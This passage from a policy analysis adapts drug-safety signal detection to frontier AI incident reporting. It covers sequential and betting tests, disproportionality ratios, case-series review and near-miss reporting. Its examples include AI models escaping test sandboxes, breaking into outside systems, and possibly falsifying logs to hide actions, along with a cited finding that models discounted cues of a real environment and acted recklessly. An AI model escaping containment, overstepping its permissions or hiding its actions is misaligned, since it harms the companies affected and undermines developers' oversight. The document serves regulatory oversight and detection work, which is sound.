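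Some of this mismatch may come from differences in scope, since the public incidents include some outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, which Abraham and colleagues exclude only in a later part of their analysis. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat news-based counts as a substitute for filings.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of public incidents per month was flat, while incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues take this to mean that growing deployment explains the number of incidents. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and even with good mileage data, there were too few incidents to rule out an unchanged rate.

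### Why repeated looks inflate false alarms

A regulator would want to update these comparisons whenever a report arrives. Each update is another chance for a fluke to cross the threshold. Pocock (1978) calculated this effect in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* for clinical trials in which researchers test the accumulating data at the 5% level and stop at the first significant result.

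| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If the number of tests is unlimited, a false alarm is certain eventually. Pocock's method uses a stricter significance level for each test, about 1% if there will be ten tests. The analyst must fix the number of tests in advance, so the method suits a committee that meets twice a year better than an office that reads each report on the day it arrives.

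Vaccine agencies needed a method for more frequent checks. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, tests data from electronic health records every week. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe its usual test, which compares the number of events so far, c, with the number expected by then, μ. The expected number comes from how many people have had the vaccine and how often the event occurs without it. When c is above μ, the test statistic is

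LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c / μ)

The analyst raises a flag as soon as the test statistic exceeds a critical value, chosen so that the chance of a false flag over the whole period is 5%.

For example, suppose an AI regulator expects two reports of some event from a developer over the monitoring period and requires at least three before it raises a flag. The critical value is then 2.35. The regulator raises a flag if the third report arrives by the time 0.62 reports were expected, the fourth by 1.07, the fifth by 1.57, or the sixth at any time in the period.

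A single test at the end of the period would also need six reports, and it would detect a tripled rate 55% of the time. The sequential test detects it 65% of the time because it keeps the threshold of six and adds earlier chances to raise a flag. These extra chances fit within the 5% limit on false alarms because the single test's false-alarm probability is only 1.7%, since its threshold must be a whole number of reports.

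Requiring a minimum number of events before the test can raise a flag also helps. Without a minimum, the test can raise a flag after a single early event, and the critical value must be higher to compensate. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six events. When 20 events are expected and the true rate is double the expected rate, a minimum of three raises the chance of detection from 92% to 94% and makes the flag slightly earlier on average.

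This test needs a baseline, and a wrong baseline can cause more errors than repeated looks at the data. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) monitored the 2009 swine flu vaccine for conditions it could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe, so every flag was false. They looked at the data in nine successive months and compared rates among vaccinated people with rates from the previous year.

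| Correction | False flags |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| For repeated looks only | 18.3% |
| For bias in the baseline only | 10.8% |
| For both | 5.4% |

They estimated the bias from the implausible conditions. An AI regulator can't do this check because it has no list of incident types that a given developer cannot cause. When they compared people with themselves at other times, there was hardly any bias, and the false-flag rate was 4.3% even without correction.

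Baseline rates can also change over time. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, a history of the Datalink's methods, describes an early trial run in which an old whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, contrary to earlier studies. Recorded seizure rates had been changing, most likely because the participating sites had become better at collecting data. AI developers that improve their monitoring could make comparisons with their earlier incident rates misleading in the same way.

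### Betting against a developer's share of use

Nobody knows the normal rate of sandbox escapes per million hours of use, so an AI regulator has no baseline for the vaccine test. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes sequential tests that need only each group's share of the population. The tests were designed for reports of harm from one system, such as a lender's algorithm, and check whether any group of people appears in the reports more often than its size would suggest.

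To apply the test to developers instead of groups of people, let s be a developer's share of use and m its long-run share of reports. The analyst chooses a factor β, such as 2, for how much over-representation to tolerate. The null hypothesis is that m is at most β × s, the null share.

One of their tests works like a wager. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical methods, explains the idea as a bettor who plays against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are then evidence against it. The bettor starts with 1 dollar and chooses a bet λ, between 0 and 1, before each report arrives. The report changes the bettor's wealth as follows:

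new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(x − βs))

Dai and colleagues track the logarithm of wealth, so each report adds ln(1 + λ(x − βs)) to a running total, where x is 1 if the report names the developer and 0 if it doesn't.

If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor cannot expect to gain from any report, whatever the bet. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of ever turning 1 dollar into K dollars is at most 1/K. The guarantee covers every moment at once, so the analyst can look after each report and stop at any time. To keep the chance of any false flag at α or below across several developers, the analyst flags a developer when its running total reaches

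ln(number of groups / α)

This is the Bonferroni correction again, but it costs less here because the number of groups enters through a logarithm.

### From over-representation to risk

A flag means that a developer accounts for more reports than its use would suggest, which could reflect more harm or more reporting. Dai and colleagues separate the two with the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of true incidents. The arithmetic follows from the definitions:

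share of reports / share of use = relative risk × (developer's report-to-incidence ratio / average ratio)

The relative risk is the developer's incidents per unit of use divided by the average for everyone. If the developer's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then over-representation by a factor of β implies a relative risk of at least β / b. In their example, a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, so its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4.

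A margin of 1.25 would be optimistic for AI developers, whose filing policies can differ far more. If one company reports three-quarters of its incidents and the average company reports a quarter, b is 3, and a flag at β = 2 is compatible with below-average risk. The analyst would need β above 3 to conclude anything about safety, but can at least state b so that reviewers can dispute it.

Dai and colleagues also tried their tests on badly skewed reporting. They used real lending data to simulate complaints about mortgage refusals, and looked for groups whose financially healthy applicants were refused too often. In one version, applicants in poor financial health were the most likely to complain. The fastest test, with β set to 1.6, raised its first flag after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

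### The test on vaccine reports

For their vaccine example, Dai and colleagues used real myocarditis reports from the US vaccine database, in the order they arrived. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is a known side effect of some COVID-19 vaccines, mainly in young men. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, estimated each group's share of vaccinations from official coverage figures, and set α at 0.1 and β at 2.

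All three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The betting version needed 61 reports of myocarditis and would have raised the flag on 23 March 2021. A version that compares the group's running count with a rising threshold needed 69. A looser form of this version needed 34, but its guarantee against false flags is only approximate. With β set to 3, the three versions needed between 70 and 111 reports.

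The result depends partly on the order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the betting version flagged a group by the hundredth report in about 80 of the shuffles. The researchers also knew beforehand to examine myocarditis, although an analyst at the time might have picked it out from case studies in early 2021.

These numbers are encouraging because they are only a few dozen reports, but young men were heavily over-represented. The mortgage example was much harder because it had 115 groups and smaller differences, and the betting test needed about 500 reports on average even with β at 1.2.

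### Six developers and a few dozen reports

Dai and colleagues intend the test for databases of individual experiences with a specific system, and exclude what they call accident catalogues, which collect one-off, large-scale events. Filings about frontier AI are closer to an accident catalogue, so applying the test to them extends it in a way Dai and colleagues did not propose. They do allow groups that are not demographic, such as patients who received the same batch of medicine, and reports could similarly be grouped by developer.

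With six developers and α at 0.1, the target is 60 dollars, or a running total of ln 60 = 4.09. Take a developer with 10% of use and β at 2, so the null share is 0.2. At the highest permitted bet, each report that names this developer multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.8, and each report that names another multiplies it by 0.8. Six reports in a row naming the developer give 34 dollars and seven give 61, so the test needs at least seven reports to flag it. Dai and colleagues start with a smaller bet and adjust it as reports come in, which raises the minimum to eight.

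When other companies' reports are mixed in, eight reports about the developer among the first ten, or nine among the first 14, would be enough at the highest bet. Developer A's five of the eight reports of unauthorised access would not be enough. They leave the bettor with 9.7 dollars, and even if A's five had all come first, the bettor's wealth would have peaked at 19 dollars.

The table below shows roughly how many reports the test needs on average for the same developer if the bettor uses the best permitted bet from the start.

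| Developer's true share of reports | Multiple of its share of use | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 145 |
| 40% | 4 | 40 |
| 50% | 5 | 22 |
| 60% | 6 | 16 |

A pool of 60 reports could therefore be enough to flag a small developer whose share of reports is four times its share of use, but probably not one whose share is three times as large. For a developer with 40% of use, the null share is 0.8, and the shortest run of reports that could produce a flag rises to 23. For a developer with half of all use, the null share is 1, and no number of reports could produce a flag unless the analyst lowered β.

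Much of this caution comes from limiting the bet to 1. With a null share of 0.2, the bettor could bet up to 5 without risking debt. A bet of 2.5 triples the wealth with each report that names the developer and halves it otherwise, so four reports in a row naming the developer would be enough. But that bet suits a developer with about 60% of the reports. If the true share is 30%, the bettor's wealth will almost certainly shrink over a long run of reports. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that a bet tuned to the wrong effect size can leave a test severely underpowered, and recommends running simulations before choosing one. It also notes that regulators are not very familiar with these methods, which matters if a company challenges a flag.

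The analyst could also test each developer separately on eight event types. This raises the target from 60 to 480 dollars, and the shortest run of reports that can reach it grows from seven to 11, all of which must be about the same type of event.

Several features of AI filings could break the guarantee. It assumes that each new report is a fresh draw, but a company that searches its old logs may file seven reports in one afternoon. The analyst should treat such a batch as one report. Filings can also change after they arrive, for example when a company withdraws a report or adds a second victim. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential tests assume the data used in earlier looks stay fixed. The plan should therefore specify whether an amended filing changes the past record or counts only from the date of the amendment.

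Shares of use change too. OpenAI's share of web traffic to AI platforms fell from about 75% to 60% during 2024 and 2025. The analyst can easily handle this by using the current share for each new report.

The test doesn't remove masking, since a large number of reports from one company still lowers every other company's share. In the invented variant where A filed 20 of the 26 reports of unauthorised access, B would have had little chance of a long run. Testing each company's absolute rate of reports per unit of use would avoid masking, but requires a baseline.

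### When a developer reports nothing

Some developers will file no reports. The rule of three gives an upper limit on their underlying reporting rate. If a developer files m reports on average, the Poisson probability of none is e^(−m). This falls to 5% when m is 3, so zero reports are compatible with an average of up to three. Dividing three by the amount of use gives the limit, which for 200 million conversations is 1.5 reports per 100 million.

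That limit applies to reported incidents. If the developer reports a share r of its incidents, the limit on true incidents is

3 / r

Reporting rates in other fields vary widely. If r were 91%, the estimated rate for collisions between aircraft and wildlife, zero reports would be compatible with about 3.3 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite research finding that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. At that rate, zero reports would be compatible with about 62 incidents.

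The formula assumes that each incident has the same independent chance of being reported. But a company may leave every incident of a certain kind unreported because its lawyers read "serious incident" narrowly. If there is a 20% chance that the company has adopted such a reading, the probability of zero reports can never fall below 20%, however many incidents occur, so no 95% limit exists.

Some of the zeros in the driverless-car data are misleading. The AI Incident Database had no incident in more than half of the months that Abraham and colleagues compared, but companies reported at least one collision to California in every one of them.

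A lack of reports can be informative when a developer has a large share of use. By chance, a company with a fifth of all use would have none of eight reports about some event 17% of the time, but it would have none of 60 reports across all subjects less than twice in a million. The company may be much safer than its competitors or may not be reporting, and the regulator has good reason to ask which.

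### Which usage data a regulator could obtain

Public figures allow only rough estimates of each developer's share of use. Web traffic leaves out use through APIs, where much agent work happens, and counts of weekly users are a poor guide to how long agents run. The right measure of exposure also depends on the event.

| Event | Suitable measure of exposure | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model escapes during a test | Hours that agents run in internal tests | Developer |
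| Deployed agent enters an outside system | Hours or tasks completed by agents with network access | Developer, perhaps cloud companies |
| Chatbot encourages self-harm | Conversations on the subject | Developer, from its own classifiers |
| Criminal uses a model for fraud | Attempts, including failed ones | Probably nobody |

Customer numbers would be the wrong denominator for break-ins like the Hugging Face one, which began inside a test, because a company with few customers may run many experimental agents. Developers rarely publish figures on internal testing, so a regulator would have to ask for them.

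California requires every company that tests driverless cars there to report the miles it drives each year, whether or not it had a collision. An AI regulator could similarly ask every developer for the same few annual totals, such as agent-hours in testing and in deployment. It would have to define the units carefully, because a company that counts idle agents would appear safer than one that doesn't.

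Approximate figures would be enough. If a company will only say that it has between 8% and 12% of use, the analyst can test it against 12%. With β at 2, the shortest run that can raise a flag then rises only from seven reports to eight, and a company may be more willing to share a range than an exact figure.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to measure because even their developers don't know how much people use them. To estimate the use of deepfake tools, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars that eight open-source projects had received on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and halved each star's weight every 24 months. Stars measure popularity among programmers, which may have little to do with how often anyone makes a deepfake. For such models, a regulator would often have to abstain, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend when the evidence is too weak.

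## From a statistical flag to an investigation

The researcher Michele Fusaroli compares a statistical flag to a fire alarm in *How to perform better disproportionality analyses*, a podcast from Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which screens the WHO's database. Many things besides a fire can set off an alarm, so the assessor should ask what caused each flag.

In the drug-agency workflow that Hartmann (2026) describes, analysts remove duplicate reports, calculate the ratios and rank the flagged pairs. Clinical reviewers then read the reports behind the highest-ranked pairs and send the pairs that still seem plausible for a final assessment. An AI regulator with a few dozen reports can read all of them, but it still has to decide which pairs justify weeks of questions to a company.

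### What each threshold costs

In an invented screen, a regulator tests 48 pairs with an expected count of two each, which would take a pool of 96 reports. Two of the pairs have a true rate three times the expected one, and the other 46 have no excess. The Poisson model from the earlier power calculation gives these averages:

| Reports needed for a flag | False flags | Real excesses found | Real excesses missed |
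|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Lowering the threshold from nine reports to six is worthwhile, because it adds about one false flag for each extra real excess it detects. Going from six to five adds about five false flags for each extra real excess, and going from five to four adds about 15. A regulator should therefore choose a threshold of five over six if it thinks missing a tripled rate is more than five times as bad as reviewing a pair with no real excess.

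That condition seems easy to meet for frontier AI, because at a threshold of five the regulator would have only about four pairs to review.

These figures for false flags per extra find assume that two pairs have a real excess. If only one did, each extra find would come with about twice as many false flags. Nobody knows in advance how many pairs have a real excess, so the regulator should count how many flagged pairs turned out to have a real problem and adjust the threshold on fixed dates.

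### Looking for ordinary explanations

The reviewer first checks whether any reports describe the same event, whether the developer and model version are right, and whether the coders chose the right event type. If the count still supports the flag after these checks, the reviewer looks for explanations other than a fault in the product.

The reason people use a product can explain a flag, as with diabetes drugs and high blood sugar. Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery, in people taking insulin, where 114 were expected. But people take insulin for diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that listed diabetes, 81 involved both insulin and ischaemic stroke, where 166 were expected. Similarly, a model that companies buy to investigate break-ins would appear in many reports of break-ins.

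Another product can also be responsible for the excess reports. The blood-pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide had 512 reports of cough against an expected 455. Patients often take it with ACE inhibitors, which are known to cause cough. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the reports that mentioned ACE inhibitors, 322 remained against an expected 331. In AI reports, the equivalent might be a third-party browser tool that several developers' agents use. If every incident involved that tool, the developer with the most reports may just have the most customers who installed it.

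Differences between users can hide a problem too. Finasteride, which doctors prescribe mainly to men, had 59 reports of breast cancer where 47 were expected, a difference too small to raise a flag. Among men alone, it had 47 reports where one was expected. An analyst with 60 AI incident reports can rarely recalculate the ratios within subgroups like this, but someone reading the reports can notice that all of a developer's incidents involve one product.

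### Reading the cases as a series

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's guidebook for drug-safety offices with small datasets concentrates on qualitative methods and manual review of cases. Eugène van Puijenbroek of the Dutch centre recommends it in the podcast and says there is no minimum number of reports, as long as a full assessment follows. Caduff-Janosa similarly writes in training slides from the Uppsala centre that reviewers of large databases start with an automated search, while reviewers of small ones rely mostly on case series and the assessment of individual reports.

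In a case series, reviewers compare all the reports of one event to find what they share. Caduff-Janosa's questions include how people use the drug, what similar drugs do, and whether a causal link is reasonable in these cases. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* says the Centre's reviewers apply the criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. These include whether the supposed cause came before the event, whether the pattern recurs in different settings, and whether a plausible mechanism connects the two.

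Developer A's five reports of unauthorised access in the invented pool might look like this:

| Invented report | Setting | How the model got in | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, March | Security test | The test network was open to the internet | The company it entered |
| 2, April | Security test | Same network setting | A, searching its logs |
| 3, April | Security test | Same network setting | A, searching its logs |
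| 4, June | Customer's coding agent | It used a password left in a file | The customer |
| 5, July | Chatbot | A criminal directed each step | Police |

Report 5 belongs under criminal misuse. Moving it leaves A with four reports of unauthorised access, and the pair then fails both the PRR and the ROR tests, as the earlier calculation showed. Reports 2 and 3 are also not fully independent of report 1, because the first incident prompted A to search its logs. These two problems leave almost no statistical evidence of a signal.

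Reading the reports nevertheless strengthened the case for an investigation. Three incidents share a cause that A can fix and that may also exist at other developers. A competitor with the same network setting would have filed no reports if it never searched its logs. The regulator should therefore write to all six developers next and ask each how it isolates its tests.

Anthropic reviewed four real break-ins in a similar way in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A reviewer who stopped at the first shared feature would have missed this second cause, and a reckless model might still do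 damage elsewhere after the network connection was closed.

After reviewing the series, assessors look for evidence outside the pool. A drug assessor uses clinical trials, observational studies and animal experiments. Unlike a drug assessor, an AI assessor can run the incident again. Testers put the same model version, with the same instructions and permissions, in a sealed copy of the environment and measure how often it breaks out, then change one setting at a time. The result is better evidence of cause than any disproportionality ratio, though it is not conclusive because a model may behave differently in the copy.

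A rerun is possible only if the developer kept the records. Sidhu and colleagues list what investigators need, including the agent's actions, any changes to its task or permissions, and the approvals people gave. They warn that the memory systems of current agents may not support this kind of tracing.

### When one report is enough

*Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010), by an international CIOMS working group, quotes the WHO's definition of a signal, under which a signal usually requires more than one report, depending on how serious the event is and how good the information is. Drug agencies use rules based on this idea alongside the statistics. The British regulator, MHRA, selects drug-event pairs by seriousness, patient group, number of cases and a list of reactions of special interest.

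The European Medicines Agency recommends a list of "designated medical events", which assessors review regardless of the counts. Medicines cause most cases of these events, which include Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and dangerous blistering of the skin. When one occurs in a patient taking a drug, the drug is a likely cause, so a reviewer does not need a high ratio to suspect it. The agency treats seriousness separately. A death is no more likely than a rash to have been caused by the drug, but overlooking a drug-related death has worse consequences. The agency suggests highlighting reports of deaths but cautions that prioritizing all of them may produce many false signals.

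A break-in by a model under test meets both conditions. People have strokes without taking insulin, but a break-in by a model can't happen without a model, and investigators can usually identify which one from the logs. They can start asking why it happened and whether it could happen again without waiting for a second report. Suicides also happen among people who have never used a chatbot, so a single report of a suicide after long conversations with one may leave the chatbot's role uncertain. A series of reports or a comparison with usage becomes more important there, though the death still justifies a close reading of that one case.

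The events of 2026 support a low bar for investigating break-ins. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, says that some incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, led to limited, voluntary investigations that found concrete lessons. Those investigations did not require a count of incidents. Disproportionality analysis would not have helped much either, because the problem was not confined to one company. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) describe break-ins by two other developers' models.

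An AI regulator's list could begin with these events:

- a model enters an outside system that nobody authorised it to enter;
- a model falsifies its logs or otherwise hides what it did from its developer;
- someone steals a frontier model's weights;
- a death or serious injury in which a model's output or action may have played a part.

The list has to stay short, or everything on it becomes routine. The European agency limits its designated events to a small subset of those it considers important and advises reviewing the list periodically.

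GovAI goes further and recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that the EU's rules do not currently require an outside investigation, even when a developer has reported an incident.

### Recording and announcing the decision

The European Medicines Agency asks organisations to fix their decision process in advance as far as possible and to document every decision. For each flag, an AI regulator could record the reports it read, the explanations it considered, the evidence it requested and the reason for its decision. Caduff-Janosa's diagram of the Uppsala process includes a useful outcome labelled "not (yet) signal". A file with that label should state what evidence would reopen it, such as one more report with the same network setting. Otherwise a new employee may read the next report without knowing that it completes a pattern.

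One office can find a signal and leave another to act on it. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Communicating signals* describes its signals as suspected causes of harm, with varying levels of likelihood. The centre sends them to national regulators, who decide whether to warn the public, change a drug's label or withdraw it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes potential signals in quarterly lists. According to FDA's *Archived Quarterly Reports*, it archives a list once it has acted on every item or decided that no action is necessary. A public entry therefore marks an open question. An AI regulator could publish a similar list by type of event, although with six developers, readers might easily guess which company an entry concerned.

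Drug researchers have a standard for reporting the analysis itself, called READUS-PV. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel of 34 experts reduced 97 proposed items to 32 recommendations. Under the standard, researchers should state any hypothesis they had beforehand, how many reports they excluded at each stage and why, and which threshold they used. They should give every result with its interval, including the results of alternative analyses, and present the case-by-case review beside the statistics. They should also declare conflicts of interest, including legal action, so a Californian office following the standard would disclose that its state is suing one of the developers in the table.

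The standard makes an analysis easier to check but doesn't ensure that it is correct. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a 2025 commentary, calls the standard's practical value in reducing false positives speculative, because nobody had yet tested it on real analyses.

### The danger of ranking developers

The standard exists because many published analyses were poor. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues cite reviews in which over 75% of disproportionality studies omitted essential information and more than two-thirds of authors overstated or misread their findings. Cutroneo and colleagues describe three common forms of this "spin": inferring that the drug caused the event, calculating how often the event happens, and ranking drugs by risk. Ranking AI developers by PRR would be the same mistake as ranking drugs by risk.

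The number of papers mining the American database for signals grew from about 100 in 2021 to 600 in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). One paper presented pulmonary hypertension as a side effect of sildenafil, which doctors prescribe for that condition. Khouri and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Misuse of Pharmacovigilance Reporting Systems*, warn that such papers cause unfounded alarm and can change what doctors and patients do. Khouri told Retraction Watch that patients may stop taking a drug after reading such warnings about it.

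Journals responded by restricting these studies. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety*, where they made up nearly 60% of the papers in 2024, stopped considering them in July 2025 unless its editors had invited them. The publisher Frontiers began requiring independent validation with other data. Its pharmacology journal has rejected 739 submissions based on the American database since July 2024 and published nine since it updated its guidelines in 2025.

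Fusaroli argues in the podcast that bans will just send weak papers to other journals while blocking useful ones. Some of these analyses have been right. Retraction Watch mentions one that linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer. Further studies corroborated the link, and the drug's label was changed as a result. Fusaroli would prefer that journals require a case review and outside evidence each time, much as Frontiers does.

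Evidence that disproportionality bears some relation to risk gives little support for ranking AI developers. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* discusses a comparison of 15 drug-event pairs in which the ratios from spontaneous reports correlated with the relative risks from observational studies. The researchers had chosen pairs for which the evidence was already strong enough for European regulators to act, so the correlation reveals little about a table in which most of the high ratios may be due to chance or reporting habits.

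Ranking AI developers by their ratios could also discourage reporting. Anyone can produce such a ranking in an afternoon from a public incident database, and customers might then move to the company with the lowest ratio. If its ratio was lowest because it disclosed the least, the ranking would reward that and give other developers a reason to file fewer reports. A regulator can reduce this risk by publishing the signals its reviewers have confirmed, with the mechanism and remedy for each, and keeping the ratios on file for those who need to check its work.

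### Counting near misses

A shortage of reports limits all these methods, and one remedy is to collect reports of more kinds of event. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Wei and Heim define near misses as events that could have led to harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues say that established high-risk industries formally use near misses to detect hazards, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has occurred.

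Adding 240 near misses to the 60 invented reports would bring the pool to 300. In the earlier calculation, that was enough to detect a tripled rate 95% of the time, even when screening 48 pairs. But this detection rate would apply only if near misses follow the same pattern as incidents, and they may not.

| Invented reports | A's reports of unauthorised access | Others' reports of unauthorised access | PRR |
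|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 5 of 15 | 3 of 45 | 5.0 |
| Near misses | 20 of 100 | 28 of 140 | 1.0 |
| Both together | 25 of 115 | 31 of 185 | 1.3 |

Combining the two kinds of report almost eliminates A's excess, so the analyst should keep them in separate tables. Comparing the tables may also be informative. Across both kinds of report, A's models reached an outside system in five of 25 cases, and the other developers' models did so in three of 31. A's containment could be weaker, or A could be worse at noticing attempts that fail. The difference could also be luck, since a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 24% of the time.

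The main objection to a wider reporting duty is that the number of near misses reported will depend heavily on how well each company monitors its models. A harmful incident often has a victim who may complain, but a blocked attempt usually leaves traces only in the developer's own logs. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, but few people outside the developer see a near miss.

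Widening the reporting duty also makes it harder to compare counts from before and after the change. If the invented pool went from 60 reports one year to 300 the next because the law had changed, the fivefold rise would not be evidence of any change in the models. The regulator can reduce this problem by asking on the form whether the old rule would have required the report. Reports marked "yes" continue the old series, and the rest start a new one. The old series would still not be fully comparable across the change, because a company that searches its logs for near misses will also find incidents it had overlooked.

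GovAI also recommends piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. Companies could then report incidents that lawyers now advise them not to disclose, and the counts would shift again. If both reforms took effect on the same date for every developer, the analyst would have to adjust for one break in the data instead of several.
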